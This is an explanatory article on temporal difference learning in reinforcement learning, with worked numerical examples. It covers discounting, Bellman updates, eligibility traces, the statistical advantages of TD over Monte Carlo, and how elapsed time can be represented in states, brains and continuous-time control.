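# Temporal difference learning, discounted value and the representation of time

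## How temporal difference learning values the future without forecasting rewards

Temporal difference (TD) learning is a method for estimating, from experience, how much reward will follow a given situation. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards instead of being given the correct answers. In the early 1990s, a backgammon program that used the method learned to play about as well as the best human players. Neuroscientists have since found that the activity of neurons that release dopamine closely resembles the method's error signal.

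TD learning gives each situation a single number for all the reward still to come, with later reward counting for less. The number does not specify what will arrive or when. Researchers disagree about whether a learner needs more than this. Some think the description of the situation should include time. Others would have the learner keep many such numbers, build an explicit timeline of the future, work backwards from rewards when they arrive, or rely on a shorter chain of estimates. Judging between these proposals requires knowing how the number is learned.

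The computer scientist Richard Sutton named temporal difference (TD) learning and gave the first thorough analysis of it. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) introduces the idea with a weather forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on the coming Saturday. Suppose the forecaster says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A conventional learning method corrects all the week's estimates only after Saturday's weather is known. A TD method raises the estimate for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's estimate is available, because Tuesday's estimate is based on more information.

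### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning usually divides time into steps. At each step the learner is in some *state*, which is its description of the present situation, such as the position of the pieces on a board or a robot's location and battery charge. It acts, receives a *reward*, which is a number that may be zero or negative, and finds itself in a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions.

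A small example with three states, A, B and C, shows how everything in this section works. Every trial goes from A to B to C and then ends. Leaving C gives a reward of 1, and the earlier moves give none. The learner has no choices to make, so it only has to work out what each state is worth.

The quantity to estimate is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a *discount factor* once for every step of delay. With γ (gamma) for the discount factor, r₁ for the reward on the next move, r₂ for the reward on the move after that, and so on, the return G is

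G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and in the example it is 0.9. A reward on the next move counts in full, so the return from C is 1. From B the same reward is one step further away, so the return is 0.9. From A it is two steps further away than from C, so the return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Many tasks have no natural end. In these tasks, a discount factor γ below 1 keeps the return finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Without discounting, a learner that received a reward of 1 on every step forever would have an infinite return, as would one that received 2. The discount factor also determines how far-sighted the learner is. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

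The weights 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the *effective horizon*, which is a rough measure of how far ahead the learner looks. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The weights shrink gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away still keeps about 35% of its worth, and in an endless stream of equal rewards the first ten make up only about 65% of the return. It takes 22 steps to reach 90%. Discounting can also be interpreted as risk. If the world had a 1 − γ chance of ending after each step and the learner did not discount, its expected total would be the same, and the world would last 1/(1 − γ) steps on average.

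The effective horizon is measured in steps, not seconds. A robot that makes one decision a second at γ = 0.9 has an effective horizon of ten seconds. If its designer speeds it up to ten decisions a second without changing γ, the horizon shrinks to one second. Restoring the ten-second horizon requires a γ of about 0.99.

In most tasks, the same state can lead to different returns by chance. The *value* of a state is its expected return, the average over everything that could follow when the learner keeps to its policy. Nothing in the example is random, so the values of A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If leaving C gave a reward of 1 on half of the trials and no reward on the others, all three values would halve.

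Values help with temporal *credit assignment*, which Cichosz, in *Truncating Temporal Differences*, calls the key problem of learning from delayed reward. The problem is to work out which earlier events or actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome several steps later. In the example, the reward arrives on the way out of C, but every trial that reaches C passes through A and B first. A learner that credited only the last state would never learn that A is worth being in.

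### The Bellman equation

All of TD learning rests on one rearrangement. Take the return, set the first reward aside, and pull a factor of γ out of everything else:

G = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + γ²r₄ + …)

What stands in the brackets is again a return, namely the return as seen from the next state. So the return now equals the next reward plus γ times the return one step later. Averaging both sides over everything that could happen gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. With v(s) for the value of the present state s, s′ for the state that follows, and E for the average,

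v(s) = E[r₁ + γv(s′)]

The value of a state is the expected reward on leaving it plus the discounted expected value of the next state. This expresses an infinite sum of discounted rewards as a relation between the values of successive states.

The averaging step assumes that the future from s′ depends only on s′, not on what came before. This is the Markov property, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) expresses by describing the state as a sufficient summary of all past information relevant to future decisions. The assumption holds in the example because the learner can tell A, B and C apart. If the three looked identical, the learner would have only one value for all of them, which could not equal 0.81, 0.9 and 1 at once.

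Someone who already knows how the world works can solve the Bellman equation by working backwards from the end. C is worth 1, so B is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is dynamic programming, and Gammelli and colleagues name two obstacles to using it widely. First, it needs an accurate model of what follows what and of the reward or penalty at each step, which designers often lack when friction and physical contact are involved. Second, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Ten variables with ten possible settings each make ten billion states, and the calculation has to visit every one of them at each stage. Reinforcement learning keeps the Bellman recursion but replaces the model with information from the moves the learner makes.

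### The TD(0) update

Suppose the learner keeps a table with one number V(s) for each state, its current estimate of that state's value. The entries start at zero. Each time it moves from a state s to a state s′ and receives a reward r, it changes the entry for s:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This is TD(0), the simplest TD method. The expression r + γV(s′) is the target, an estimate of what s is worth based on the reward that has just arrived and the table's existing entry for the next state. The expression in square brackets is the *TD error*, which is the target minus the table's current entry for s. It is positive when things look better than that entry implied and negative when they look worse. The *learning rate* α (alpha) sets how much of the error the learner corrects in each update. At 0.5, the rate in the example, each update moves the entry halfway to the target.

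The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives two reasons why this target is only an estimate. The target uses one actual move instead of the Bellman equation's average over all possible moves, and it uses V(s′), which may be wrong, instead of the true value. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*. Sutton and Tanner, who later extended the method, call it "learning a guess from a guess" in *Temporal-Difference Networks* (2015).

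On the first trial, the learner moves from A to B. The reward and the entries for A and B are all 0, so the TD error is 0 and nothing changes. The same happens when the learner leaves B. When it leaves C, the reward is 1, and the next value counts as 0 because the trial ends there. The TD error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the learner adds half of it to the entry for C, which rises from 0 to 0.5.

On the second trial, the move from A to B still produces no error because B's entry is still 0. The move from B to C brings no reward, but it now produces an error because C's entry is 0.5. The target for B is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so B's entry rises halfway to that target, from 0 to 0.225. The reward then arrives again, and C's entry rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

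A's estimate first changes on the third trial. Its target is 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025, so the estimate rises to 0.101. B rises to 0.45 and C to 0.875. After ten trials the estimates are 0.766, 0.890 and 0.999, and they converge to 0.81, 0.9 and 1. At convergence every TD error is zero: leaving A gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81, leaving B gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9, and leaving C gives 1 + 0 − 1. The values then satisfy the Bellman equation, although the learner had no model of the chain and never solved the equation directly.

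The reward's effect on the estimates moves back one state per trial. In a chain of a hundred states, all starting at zero, the first state's estimate would stay at zero for 99 trials. Sutton noted this slowness in 1988 and suggested storing the whole trial, then updating the states in reverse order. In the example, C would go to 0.5, then B would move towards 0.9 × 0.5 and reach 0.225, and then A would reach 0.101, all in one trial. However, the learner could no longer update during the trial, because it would have to start with the last state.

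The TD error can also be used for credit assignment when the learner has a choice of actions. In one algorithm that Cichosz reviews, the learner keeps a score for each action in each state and changes it by the same error that corrects the value. Suppose that after the third trial a second exit opens in A, leading to a dead end worth nothing. Moving to B gives a TD error of 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.101, or about 0.30, so that action's score goes up. Moving into the dead end gives −0.10, so that action's score goes down. The learner gets this feedback immediately, while the reward is still two moves away.

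The origin of the rule is a little unclear. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its evaluation of each position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next. Hutter and Legg (2008), in *Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate*, trace the first explicit TD learning rule to a 1977 paper by Ian Witten on adaptive control. Witten sketched a proof that the estimates converge, but Sutton later reported in a footnote that many steps were missing and that the theorem appeared to be false. In his own paper, Sutton separated TD learning from the larger control systems in which it had been used and treated it as a general way to learn predictions. He proved that the average predictions of TD(0) converge to the correct ones for processes that are certain to end, if the learning rate is small enough and the state descriptions are linearly independent. A table with a separate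 entry for each state meets the second condition.

### Monte Carlo learning, n-step targets and eligibility traces

The obvious alternative to bootstrapping is to wait. *Monte Carlo* learning lets the trial finish, computes the return that actually followed each state, and moves the state's estimate towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

In the example, the returns from A, B and C are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 on every trial. With α = 0.5, the first trial changes all three estimates, to 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5.

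If the table stays fixed during a trial, the Monte Carlo error for a state equals the sum of the TD errors from that state onwards, each discounted by its delay. *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a commute, where the rewards are minutes of travel and γ is 1. A commuter coming off the highway expects to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later the commuter is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10, which makes 20 in all, for a TD error of 5. After ten more minutes, by which time the commuter had expected to be home, the commuter reaches the home street with 3 minutes to go, for an error of 3. The last stretch takes the expected 3 minutes, for an error of 0. The drive from the highway took 23 minutes instead of the forecast 15, and the Monte Carlo error of 8 is the sum of 5, 3 and 0. Monte Carlo learning uses all 8 minutes to correct the estimate made on leaving the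 highway, while TD(0) uses the first 5 to correct that estimate and the other 3 to correct the one made behind the truck.

Between the two lie *n-step targets*. The learner collects n actual rewards and only then bootstraps. The two-step target, for instance, is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s″)

where s″ is the state two moves on. On the first trial of the example the two-step target for B already includes the reward of 1, so B goes to 0.45. The two-step target for A stops at C, whose entry is still 0 when the learner gets there, and so A stays at 0 until the second trial. With three-step targets A's target includes the reward as well, and the method has become Monte Carlo learning. A larger n carries news back faster and leans less on the table's entries: the largest error of the average n-step target, over all states, is at most γⁿ times the largest error in the table. Against this, the learner has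 to wait n steps before each update.

An *eligibility trace* gets a similar effect without the waiting. Each state carries a second number, its trace, which goes up by 1 when the learner visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ on every step after that. The new parameter λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. At each step the learner computes one ordinary TD error and applies it to every state in proportion to its trace:

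V(s) ← V(s) + α × (TD error) × (trace of s)

This method is called TD(λ). If λ = 0.5, each trace is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 at every step. When the learner leaves C on the first trial, C has a trace of 1, B has 0.45 and A has 0.45² = 0.2025. The TD error of 1 raises the value of C to 0.5, B to 0.225 and A to 0.101. If λ = 0, only the state just left has a trace, and the method is TD(0). If λ = 1, the traces are 1 for C, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for A, and the update gives the Monte Carlo values.

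TD(λ) can also be described by looking forward in time. It moves each estimate approximately towards a weighted average of all the n-step targets. The one-step target has weight 1 − λ, the two-step target has weight (1 − λ)λ, and so on, and the full return gets the remaining weight. For A on the first trial with λ = 0.5, the one-step and two-step targets are both 0, and the full return of 0.81 has a weight of 0.25. The average is 0.2025, and half of that is the same 0.101.

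The table shows the estimates for A, B and C after each of the first three trials, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5.

| Method | After trial 1 | After trial 2 | After trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.225, 0.75 | 0.101, 0.45, 0.875 |
| Two-step targets | 0, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.203, 0.675, 0.75 | 0.405, 0.788, 0.875 |
| TD(λ), λ = 0.5 | 0.101, 0.225, 0.5 | 0.253, 0.45, 0.75 | 0.405, 0.619, 0.875 |
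| Monte Carlo and TD(1) | 0.405, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.608, 0.675, 0.75 | 0.709, 0.788, 0.875 |
| True values | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 |

Monte Carlo learning is faster in this example because every trial is the same, so a single return gives the correct value. When outcomes vary by chance, single returns are noisy, and TD methods often learn more from the same experience, though errors in bootstrapped estimates can build up along a long chain.

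A Monte Carlo learner must store the trial until it ends and then make all its corrections at once, whereas a learner with traces spreads the same work evenly over the steps. Sutton showed that TD(1) makes the same total change per trial as the standard supervised method, and that for sequences of up to M steps it often needs only about 1/M of the memory and peak computing speed.

None of these methods determines what α should be. A rate of 0.5 suits a chain with no randomness. If leaving C were rewarded only half of the time, C's estimate would keep jumping up after each rewarded trial and down after each unrewarded one. The usual remedy is to shrink α as experience accumulates. Hutter and Legg tried to remove the need to choose α. They started from the squared difference between estimates and actual returns, replaced the future part of each return with the current estimate, and solved for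 the table of estimates that minimized the error. The resulting update has the same form as TD(λ), except that the rate is calculated from how often the learner has visited the two states involved. On a chain of 51 states with γ = 0.99, they found no fixed rate at which ordinary TD(λ) performed comparably, though rates that shrank over time narrowed the gap.

### What the learner estimates, and what the number loses

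It would be wrong to say that TD learning makes no predictions. A value is a prediction of a total. What the learner never estimates is the separate items that make up the total. Because an average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the value of a state has two equivalent forms:

v(s) = E[r₁] + γE[r₂] + γ²E[r₃] + …

v(s) = E[r₁ + γv(s′)]

The first definition has a term for every future reward. Sutton and Tanner call this kind extensive because it ties the prediction to data that the learner could in principle observe. They contrast it with the TD definition, which ties the prediction to other predictions and is the form TD(0) uses. The program has no variable for the expected reward two or three steps from now. When B's estimate rises to 0.225 on the second trial, the update uses a reward of 0 and C's entry of 0.5, with no forecast that a reward of 1 will come on the following move. The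 later reward affects B's estimate only as part of C's total.

To forecast the rewards one by one, the learner could store, for each state in the example, the expected reward on each of the next three moves. That makes 0, 0, 1 for A; 0, 1, 0 for B; and 1, 0, 0 for C, or nine entries instead of three. Sutton and Tanner studied a similar problem, predicting whether a signal will appear exactly n steps ahead, and described it as one of the simplest that conventional TD methods cannot handle. They trained a separate prediction for each step, with the two-step prediction trained on the next moment's one-step prediction, the three-step prediction on the next moment's two-step prediction, and so on, so they needed 25 predictions to look 25 steps ahead.

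Expected rewards can still be recovered by rearranging the Bellman equation. The expected reward on leaving a state equals its value minus γ times the average value of what follows. The whole table of values, together with knowledge of which states follow which, is therefore enough to work out every expected reward and its place in the sequence. In the example, the expected reward is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 for A, 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 for B, and 1 for C, which has nothing after it. The value of one state alone is not enough for this calculation, and TD(0) cannot do it because it keeps no record of which states follow which.

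States can have the same value even when their future rewards differ in size and timing. In a second chain, state D leads to state E. Leaving D gives no reward and leaving E gives a reward of 0.9, so the value of E is 0.9 and the value of D is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That is also the value of A, although A is two steps from a reward of 1 and D is one step from a reward of 0.9. A state that gives an immediate reward of 1 with probability 0.81, and otherwise nothing, also has value 0.81. So does a state that begins an endless series of rewards of 0.081 per step, since 0.081 × 10 = 0.81. Because the value combines size, delay, probability and duration in one number, one can infer the delay only by already knowing the rest. For example, if the only reward is certain to come and certain to be 1, a value of 0.81 means that it is two steps away.

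Losing the delay is not a defect for a learner that seeks only the highest discounted return, because A and D are equally good by that standard. The loss matters when the task depends on timing. An animal that must reach a feeder at the moment food drops, or a program that must press a key three seconds after a tone, needs to know the delay, and a value of 0.81 does not specify it. To time its response with only a single value per state, such a learner must get this information from the state.

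## The case for discounted value with time carried in the state

A state can represent the delay if it changes as time passes. Suppose a tone sounds and a drop of juice worth 1 follows, with nothing to see or hear in between. If the learner's state is only "silence", every moment of the wait has the same value. Adding the time since the tone, as in "silence, two steps after the tone", gives each moment its own entry in the value table. With γ = 0.9 and the juice arriving on the fourth move, the four waiting states have values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A learner that must lick just as the juice falls can attach that action to the fourth state without any change to the learning rule.

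On this view, TD learning needs no separate account of time. Anything in the past that matters for the future belongs in the state, including how long ago it happened, and γ only sets how much delay reduces a reward's value. In principle this always works, since a learner could use its entire history of observations as its state, which Cheikhi and Russo (2023) point out in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* would automatically satisfy the Markov property. Practical programs have to compress that history, and the choice of what to keep affects the accuracy of the values and the amount of data the learner needs.

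### Why shared states save data

Cheikhi and Russo also give a statistical reason for bootstrapping. They compared TD with Monte Carlo learning on the same fixed set of recorded trials. Monte Carlo learning averages the returns that followed each state. TD finds the table of values that satisfies the Bellman equation when averages from the data replace the true averages.

Their main illustration is a web shop with 100 designs for its product page. Each visitor sees one design at random and either leaves or clicks through to a checkout page, which is the same for everyone. A sale is worth 1. Suppose that 1,000 visitors see each design, 10% of them click through, and 5% of those buy. The true value of each design is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

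Monte Carlo learning estimates a design's value from its own sales. With only about five sales, the typical error is about 0.0022, nearly half the value. TD estimates the value of the checkout page from all 10,000 visitors who reached it and multiplies that by the design's click rate, which reduces the typical error to about 0.0005.

The gain depends on how much of the data about later states comes from trials that started elsewhere. For a starting state s and a later state s′, Cheikhi and Russo calculate the share of all visits to s′ that came after a visit to s. They then average these shares over the later states, and s itself, giving more weight to states that trials from s visit often and that add a lot of randomness to the return. With C(s) for this average, they proved that as the data set grows,

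(mean squared error of TD) ÷ (mean squared error of Monte Carlo) → C(s)

In the shop, each design accounts for 1% of visits to the checkout, where about 95% of the randomness arises. The remaining 5% arises on the product page, where the design's share of visits is 100%. C(s) is therefore about 0.055, so the mean squared error falls 18-fold.

The benefit is often larger when the learner compares actions. Suppose one design has a click rate of 12%, so its true value is 0.006 instead of 0.005. Monte Carlo learning estimates the difference of 0.001 with a typical error of 0.0033, which makes the comparison almost useless. The typical error with TD is 0.0007. If TD overestimates the value of the checkout by a fifth, it overestimates both designs by a fifth, so their order stays the same.

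TD's advantage over Monte Carlo can be large in longer tasks. Cheikhi and Russo simulated trials that passed through a series of layers with five states each, with the next state chosen at random. With 2,000 trials of 120 steps, TD's mean squared error was about five times smaller than Monte Carlo's for the value of a starting state, and up to 100 times smaller for the difference in value between two starting states. Monte Carlo's error in the difference grew in proportion to the length of the trials, while TD's stayed constant.

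The explanation is that once two trajectories (sequences of states) reach a common state, TD uses the same estimate for everything that follows, and this estimate cancels when the learner subtracts one value from the other. Only the randomness before the meeting point matters. Cheikhi and Russo define the *crossing time* H(s, s′) as the expected number of steps before a trajectory from s and one from s′ have a state in common, when the two are paired so as to meet as early as possible. For n recorded trials, they proved that the mean squared error of TD's estimated difference is, for large n, at most

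2σ²H(s, s′) / (np)

where σ² is the largest variance that any single step adds and p is the probability that a trial visits s or s′, whichever is smaller. The length of the whole task does not appear.

TD's advantage depends on trajectories meeting, that is, passing through the same state. If the learner's state were "checkout, reached from design 7", no two designs would share a checkout state. TD's estimate for design 7 would then be its click rate times the purchase rate among its own clickers, or 100/1,000 × 5/100 = 5/1,000, which is also the Monte Carlo estimate. In another simulation, Cheikhi and Russo made trajectories meet later and later in a 20-step task. TD's advantage shrank steadily, and the two methods gave identical estimates when the trajectories met only at the end.

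If the design did influence what people bought at the checkout, a single checkout state that omits the design would violate the Markov property, and TD's estimates would be biased no matter how many visitors the shop had. Monte Carlo estimates would still be correct on average.

This complicates the case for putting time in the state. Two trajectories cross if one reaches a state that the other visited earlier. When the state includes the number of steps since the start, they cross only if they reach the same place after the same number of steps. Cheikhi and Russo give an example in which two trajectories cross after two steps but are never in the same state at the same step until both have ended. Adding a step count to the state would remove the whole benefit there. The learner does best when its state tracks elapsed time only where that time affects what follows, as it does after the tone,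 and someone or something has to decide where to track it.

### Ways of putting time into the state

The simplest method gives every step after a stimulus its own unit. Unit i has activity xᵢ = 1 when exactly i steps have begun since the stimulus, and 0 otherwise. The value is a weighted sum,

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Since only one unit is active at a time, each weight works like an entry in a table. Researchers call this representation the *complete serial compound*. It predicts specific TD errors when a reward comes early or late. In the juice example, suppose that after training the juice comes two steps early, on leaving the second state. The TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 1, as large as if the juice had been completely unexpected. The chain of units keeps running, so when the usual time passes without juice, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. If the juice comes two steps late, the error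 is −1 at the usual time and +1 when the juice arrives.

When a reward comes early, the complete serial compound predicts a second error, a dip in dopamine activity at the usual reward time. This prediction is odd, because an animal that has just drunk its juice has little reason to expect another drop. In recordings from monkeys, dopamine neurons responded to the early reward but did not show the later dip. Two alternatives to the complete serial compound address this mismatch in different ways.

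Ludvig, Sutton and Kehoe (2008) replaced the precise units with *microstimuli*, a fixed number of overlapping signals that grow weaker and broader with time. Each stimulus leaves a memory trace h that starts at 1 and decays. Each microstimulus responds most strongly when the trace is near a particular height. With m microstimuli numbered j = 1 to m, a decay rate k and a width β,

h = e^(−kt)

xⱼ = h × e^(−(h − j/m)² / 2β²)

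up to a constant factor. The value is again a weighted sum of the xⱼ. Suppose there are four microstimuli with a width of 0.08 and the trace loses about 10% of its height per step. The trace passes the heights 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 after about 2.7, 6.6 and 13.2 steps. It stays within 0.08 of the first height for about two steps, and within 0.08 of the last for more than six. The learner therefore times short delays well and long ones roughly. Lourenco, Wahlberg and Ventura (2019), in *Teaching robots to perceive time*, gave this representation to a simulated robot that had to tell short intervals from long ones.

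Because microstimuli overlap, the learner cannot place all its expectation on one step. An omitted or late reward produces a shallow negative error spread over several steps, followed by a positive error if the reward arrives. An early reward also produces a positive error. Rewards start their own microstimuli too, from which the learner can learn that another reward rarely follows immediately, and this reduces the negative error at the usual reward time. Microstimulus models have been less successful at explaining how fast animals learn.

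Daw, Courville and Touretzky (2006) treated the whole wait as a single state that lasts for a variable number of steps. A model of this kind is *semi-Markov*: what happens next depends on the current state and on how long the learner has been in it. The learner keeps a record of how long each state tends to last, its *dwell time*, and updates a value only when the state changes. With discounting, and a reward r that arrives as the state ends after d steps, the update is

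V(s) ← V(s) + α[γ^(d−1)r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s)]

If d = 1, this is ordinary TD(0). In the juice example, the waiting state lasts four steps, so its value is 0.9³ = 0.729. If the juice comes after two steps, the error is 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171. The error doesn't dip at the usual time, because the juice has already ended the waiting state. If the juice comes after six steps, the error on its arrival is 0.9⁵ − 0.729, or about −0.14.

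The simple update assumes that the learner can always tell when a state has ended. Daw and colleagues dropped that assumption and had the learner infer the state from what it observed. If some tones bring no juice, silence beyond the usual dwell time suggests that the waiting state has ended without a reward. The expected value falls at about that time, which gives a negative error, and juice that arrives later gives a positive one. The learner can tell when silence becomes informative only because it has learned the dwell times.

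The remaining approach is to let a program construct its own state. A *recurrent neural network* feeds its activity at one step back into itself at the next, so its activity can carry traces of the past. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained such a network with TD learning. With oₜ for the observation at step t and zₜ for the activity of the network's units,

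zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Vₜ = w · zₜ

The TD error adjusts both the weights w and the connections inside f. No one defines the states for the network or specifies that time matters.

Hennig and colleagues modeled two experiments in which mice smelled an odor and received a liquid reward between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. The reward always came in one experiment and was omitted on 10% of trials in the other. When the reward is certain, a long wait means that it must be close, so the later it arrives, the smaller the prediction error. When the reward may be omitted, a long wait is also evidence that it won't come. If the nine possible reward times were equally likely, the chance that the reward was still coming would fall from 90% at the odor to 50% just before the last possible time, and a late reward would be more surprising than an early one.

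The mice's dopamine activity and the trained networks' TD errors both followed this pattern, falling with later rewards in the first experiment and rising in the second. Hennig and colleagues also compared the networks with an ideal observer that knew the rules of the task and calculated the probability of each hidden state. A weighted sum of the trained networks' unit activity explained 61% and 67% of the variance in those probabilities in the two tasks, compared with 38% and 41% before training. The networks had to produce only one number at each step, but they learned to track elapsed time because that number depended on it. Recurrent agents have also learned to time intervals in other tasks.

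### A ready-made clock for every stimulus

The complete serial compound and microstimuli both provide a *temporal basis*, a set of internal signals that change after an event and so encode the time since it. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) argues that a brain could not have such a basis ready in advance. Before training, an animal cannot know which sights, sounds and smells will predict a reward, so each would need its own chain of signals from the start. The animal cannot know the delay either, so each chain would have to cover the longest delay the animal might need to learn. The same neurons would also have to fire at the same point after the stimulus every time, despite noise and gradual changes in the brain.

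With a complete serial compound, a learner that can distinguish 1,000 stimuli and time each of them for ten seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second, needs 100,000 units. Most of these would never precede a reward. Because each stimulus has a separate chain, the learner also loses the benefit of shared states and can't apply what it learns about the third step after a tone to the third step after a light.

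One possible solution is to use a single clock for all stimuli. A recurrent network with fixed random connections might serve, since any stimulus would set off a changing pattern of activity. Cone and colleagues simulated such a network in a world with three stimuli, where a reward always came one second after C, and A and B were unrelated to the reward. The network's activity after C differed depending on whether A and B had come before it in the order A, B or B, A, so no pattern consistently corresponded to half a second since C. Training could make the network ignore A and B, but the trainer would already have to know that C was the relevant stimulus, which is what the animal is trying to learn.

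Cone and colleagues propose a theory called FLEX (Flexibly Learned Errors in Expected Reward), in which the temporal basis is learned, and only for stimuli that lead to reward. In their simulation, each stimulus excites a group of neurons called Timers, which at first respond only briefly. This activity leaves temporary traces at the connections between them. When a reward arrives a second later, it triggers dopamine release, which converts the traces into stronger connections. Over repeated trials, the Timers fire for longer, until their activity lasts from the stimulus to the reward. Other neurons, called Messengers, fire as the Timers fall silent. The Messengers come to activate inhibitory neurons when the reward is expected, and these inhibitory neurons suppress the dopamine response to it. Meanwhile, the stimulus begins to trigger a dopamine response. By the end of training, the dopamine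 neurons behave much as TD learning predicts, although the model has no neurons that represent value.

Some evidence suggests that animals learn their temporal bases. Neurons in the striatum and hippocampus fire one after another during the delay between a stimulus and a reward, mostly after the animal has learned the association. When experimenters lengthened the delay, the sequences in the striatum stretched to fill it and those in the hippocampus rearranged themselves, neither of which would happen with a fixed set of delay units.

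FLEX also differs from TD learning during training. In TD learning, the errors over a trial that starts from zero value add up to no more than the reward, because each gain in value at one step appears as a subtraction at the next. In FLEX, the response to the stimulus grows before the response to the reward shrinks, so the total can temporarily exceed its starting level. Cone and colleagues reanalyzed published recordings and found such a rise. One data set consisted of 96 recordings from individual neurons at different stages of training, so part of its rise could reflect which neurons the experimenters recorded. If the rise is real, it counts against the idea that dopamine is a pure TD error, whatever temporal basis the brain has.

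Cone and colleagues' simulation handles delays of up to several seconds. They say that additional mechanisms in the model neurons would extend this to tens of seconds, and that delays of minutes would need something different. They also suggest that once a temporal basis exists, TD learning might use it. That would preserve the idea that time belongs in the state, but some process other than TD learning would first have to discover which stimulus matters and how long the delay is.

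Trained recurrent networks offer another reply. Hennig and colleagues used the TD error itself to shape the temporal basis, so no other process had to find the delay first. They also found that some untrained networks could estimate value accurately, though their tasks had a single odor and none of the distracting stimuli that made the fixed network of Cone and colleagues fail. Cone and colleagues accept that trained networks can learn without a ready-made basis, but they object to the training method, *backpropagation through time*, which works out how each connection affected later errors by going back through the network's whole recent history. They consider it implausible that neurons could do this with the information available at each connection. *Online reinforcement learning of state representation in recurrent network* addresses this objection with a network that learns its states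 from TD errors as it goes along, using random feedback connections instead of the exact ones that backpropagation requires.

The objection has much less force for artificial agents. A program can count steps perfectly, and its designer can use backpropagation. The designer's problem, which Cheikhi and Russo identified, is that a separate count for every stimulus is accurate but wastes data.

### Steps and seconds

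A second objection, which applies to machines as much as to animals, is that discounting per step makes a robot more short-sighted the more often it makes decisions. The length of a step usually depends on the camera, the motor or the simulator rather than the task. At γ = 0.9 and one decision a second, a reward three seconds away has a weight of 0.729. At ten decisions a second, the same reward is 30 steps away and has a weight of 0.04. At 50 decisions a second, its weight is about one ten-millionth.

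The correction is simple. Let γ be the discount per second and Δ the length of a step in seconds. The discount per step should be

γ^Δ

At ten decisions a second, the discount per step is 0.9^0.1, or about 0.9895, and 30 steps again give a weight of 0.729. Rewards that accumulate continuously also need scaling. A reward of 1 per second should count as Δ per step, or the robot would collect ten times as much for acting ten times as often. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) shows that with both corrections the values converge as the steps become shorter. The effective horizon also converges, from 10 seconds for one-second steps to 9.54 seconds for steps of a tenth of a second, with a limit of about 9.49 seconds. Semi-Markov learning includes the same discount correction, since it discounts a state that lasts d steps by γ^d.

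This restores the values of states but leaves a problem with actions. Many programs learn an *action value* Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They then choose the action with the highest value. Q-learning learns these values by bootstrapping from the best next action. With short steps, each action lasts so briefly that it hardly affects the return.

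Suppose a robot can reach its charger in three seconds and gets a reward of 1 there. It can drive there immediately or wait one step first. With a discount of 0.9 per second, the values are as follows.

| Step length | Drive at once | Wait one step first | Difference | Difference ÷ step length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.0729 | 0.0729 |
| 0.1 s | 0.729 | 0.7214 | 0.0076 | 0.0764 |
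| 0.01 s | 0.729 | 0.7282 | 0.0008 | 0.0768 |

At steps of a hundredth of a second, a robot whose estimates are off by 0.005 may easily prefer to wait. It faces the same choice at every step and can go on making the same mistake. The cause is visible in the Bellman equation for a short step. If r(s, a) is the reward per second,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a)Δ + γ^Δ V(s′)

As the time step Δ shrinks, the reward term approaches 0, γ^Δ approaches 1, and the next state s′ approaches s, so the value of every action approaches V(s). Tallec and colleagues proved this for smoothly changing environments, following an argument Leemon Baird made in the 1990s, and concluded that there is no Q-learning in continuous time.

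Baird's remedy was to learn the last column of the table. The difference between an action's value and the state's value shrinks in proportion to the step, so dividing it by the step length keeps it at a usable size. *Continuous-Time Value Iteration for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives what this ratio becomes in the limit:

reward per second + rate at which the action changes the value − ρV(s)

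where ρ = −ln γ is the discount rate per second, about 0.105 here. Waiting brings no reward and leaves the value unchanged, so its score is −0.105 × 0.729, or about −0.077. Driving raises the value just fast enough to cancel the discounting, and its score is 0.

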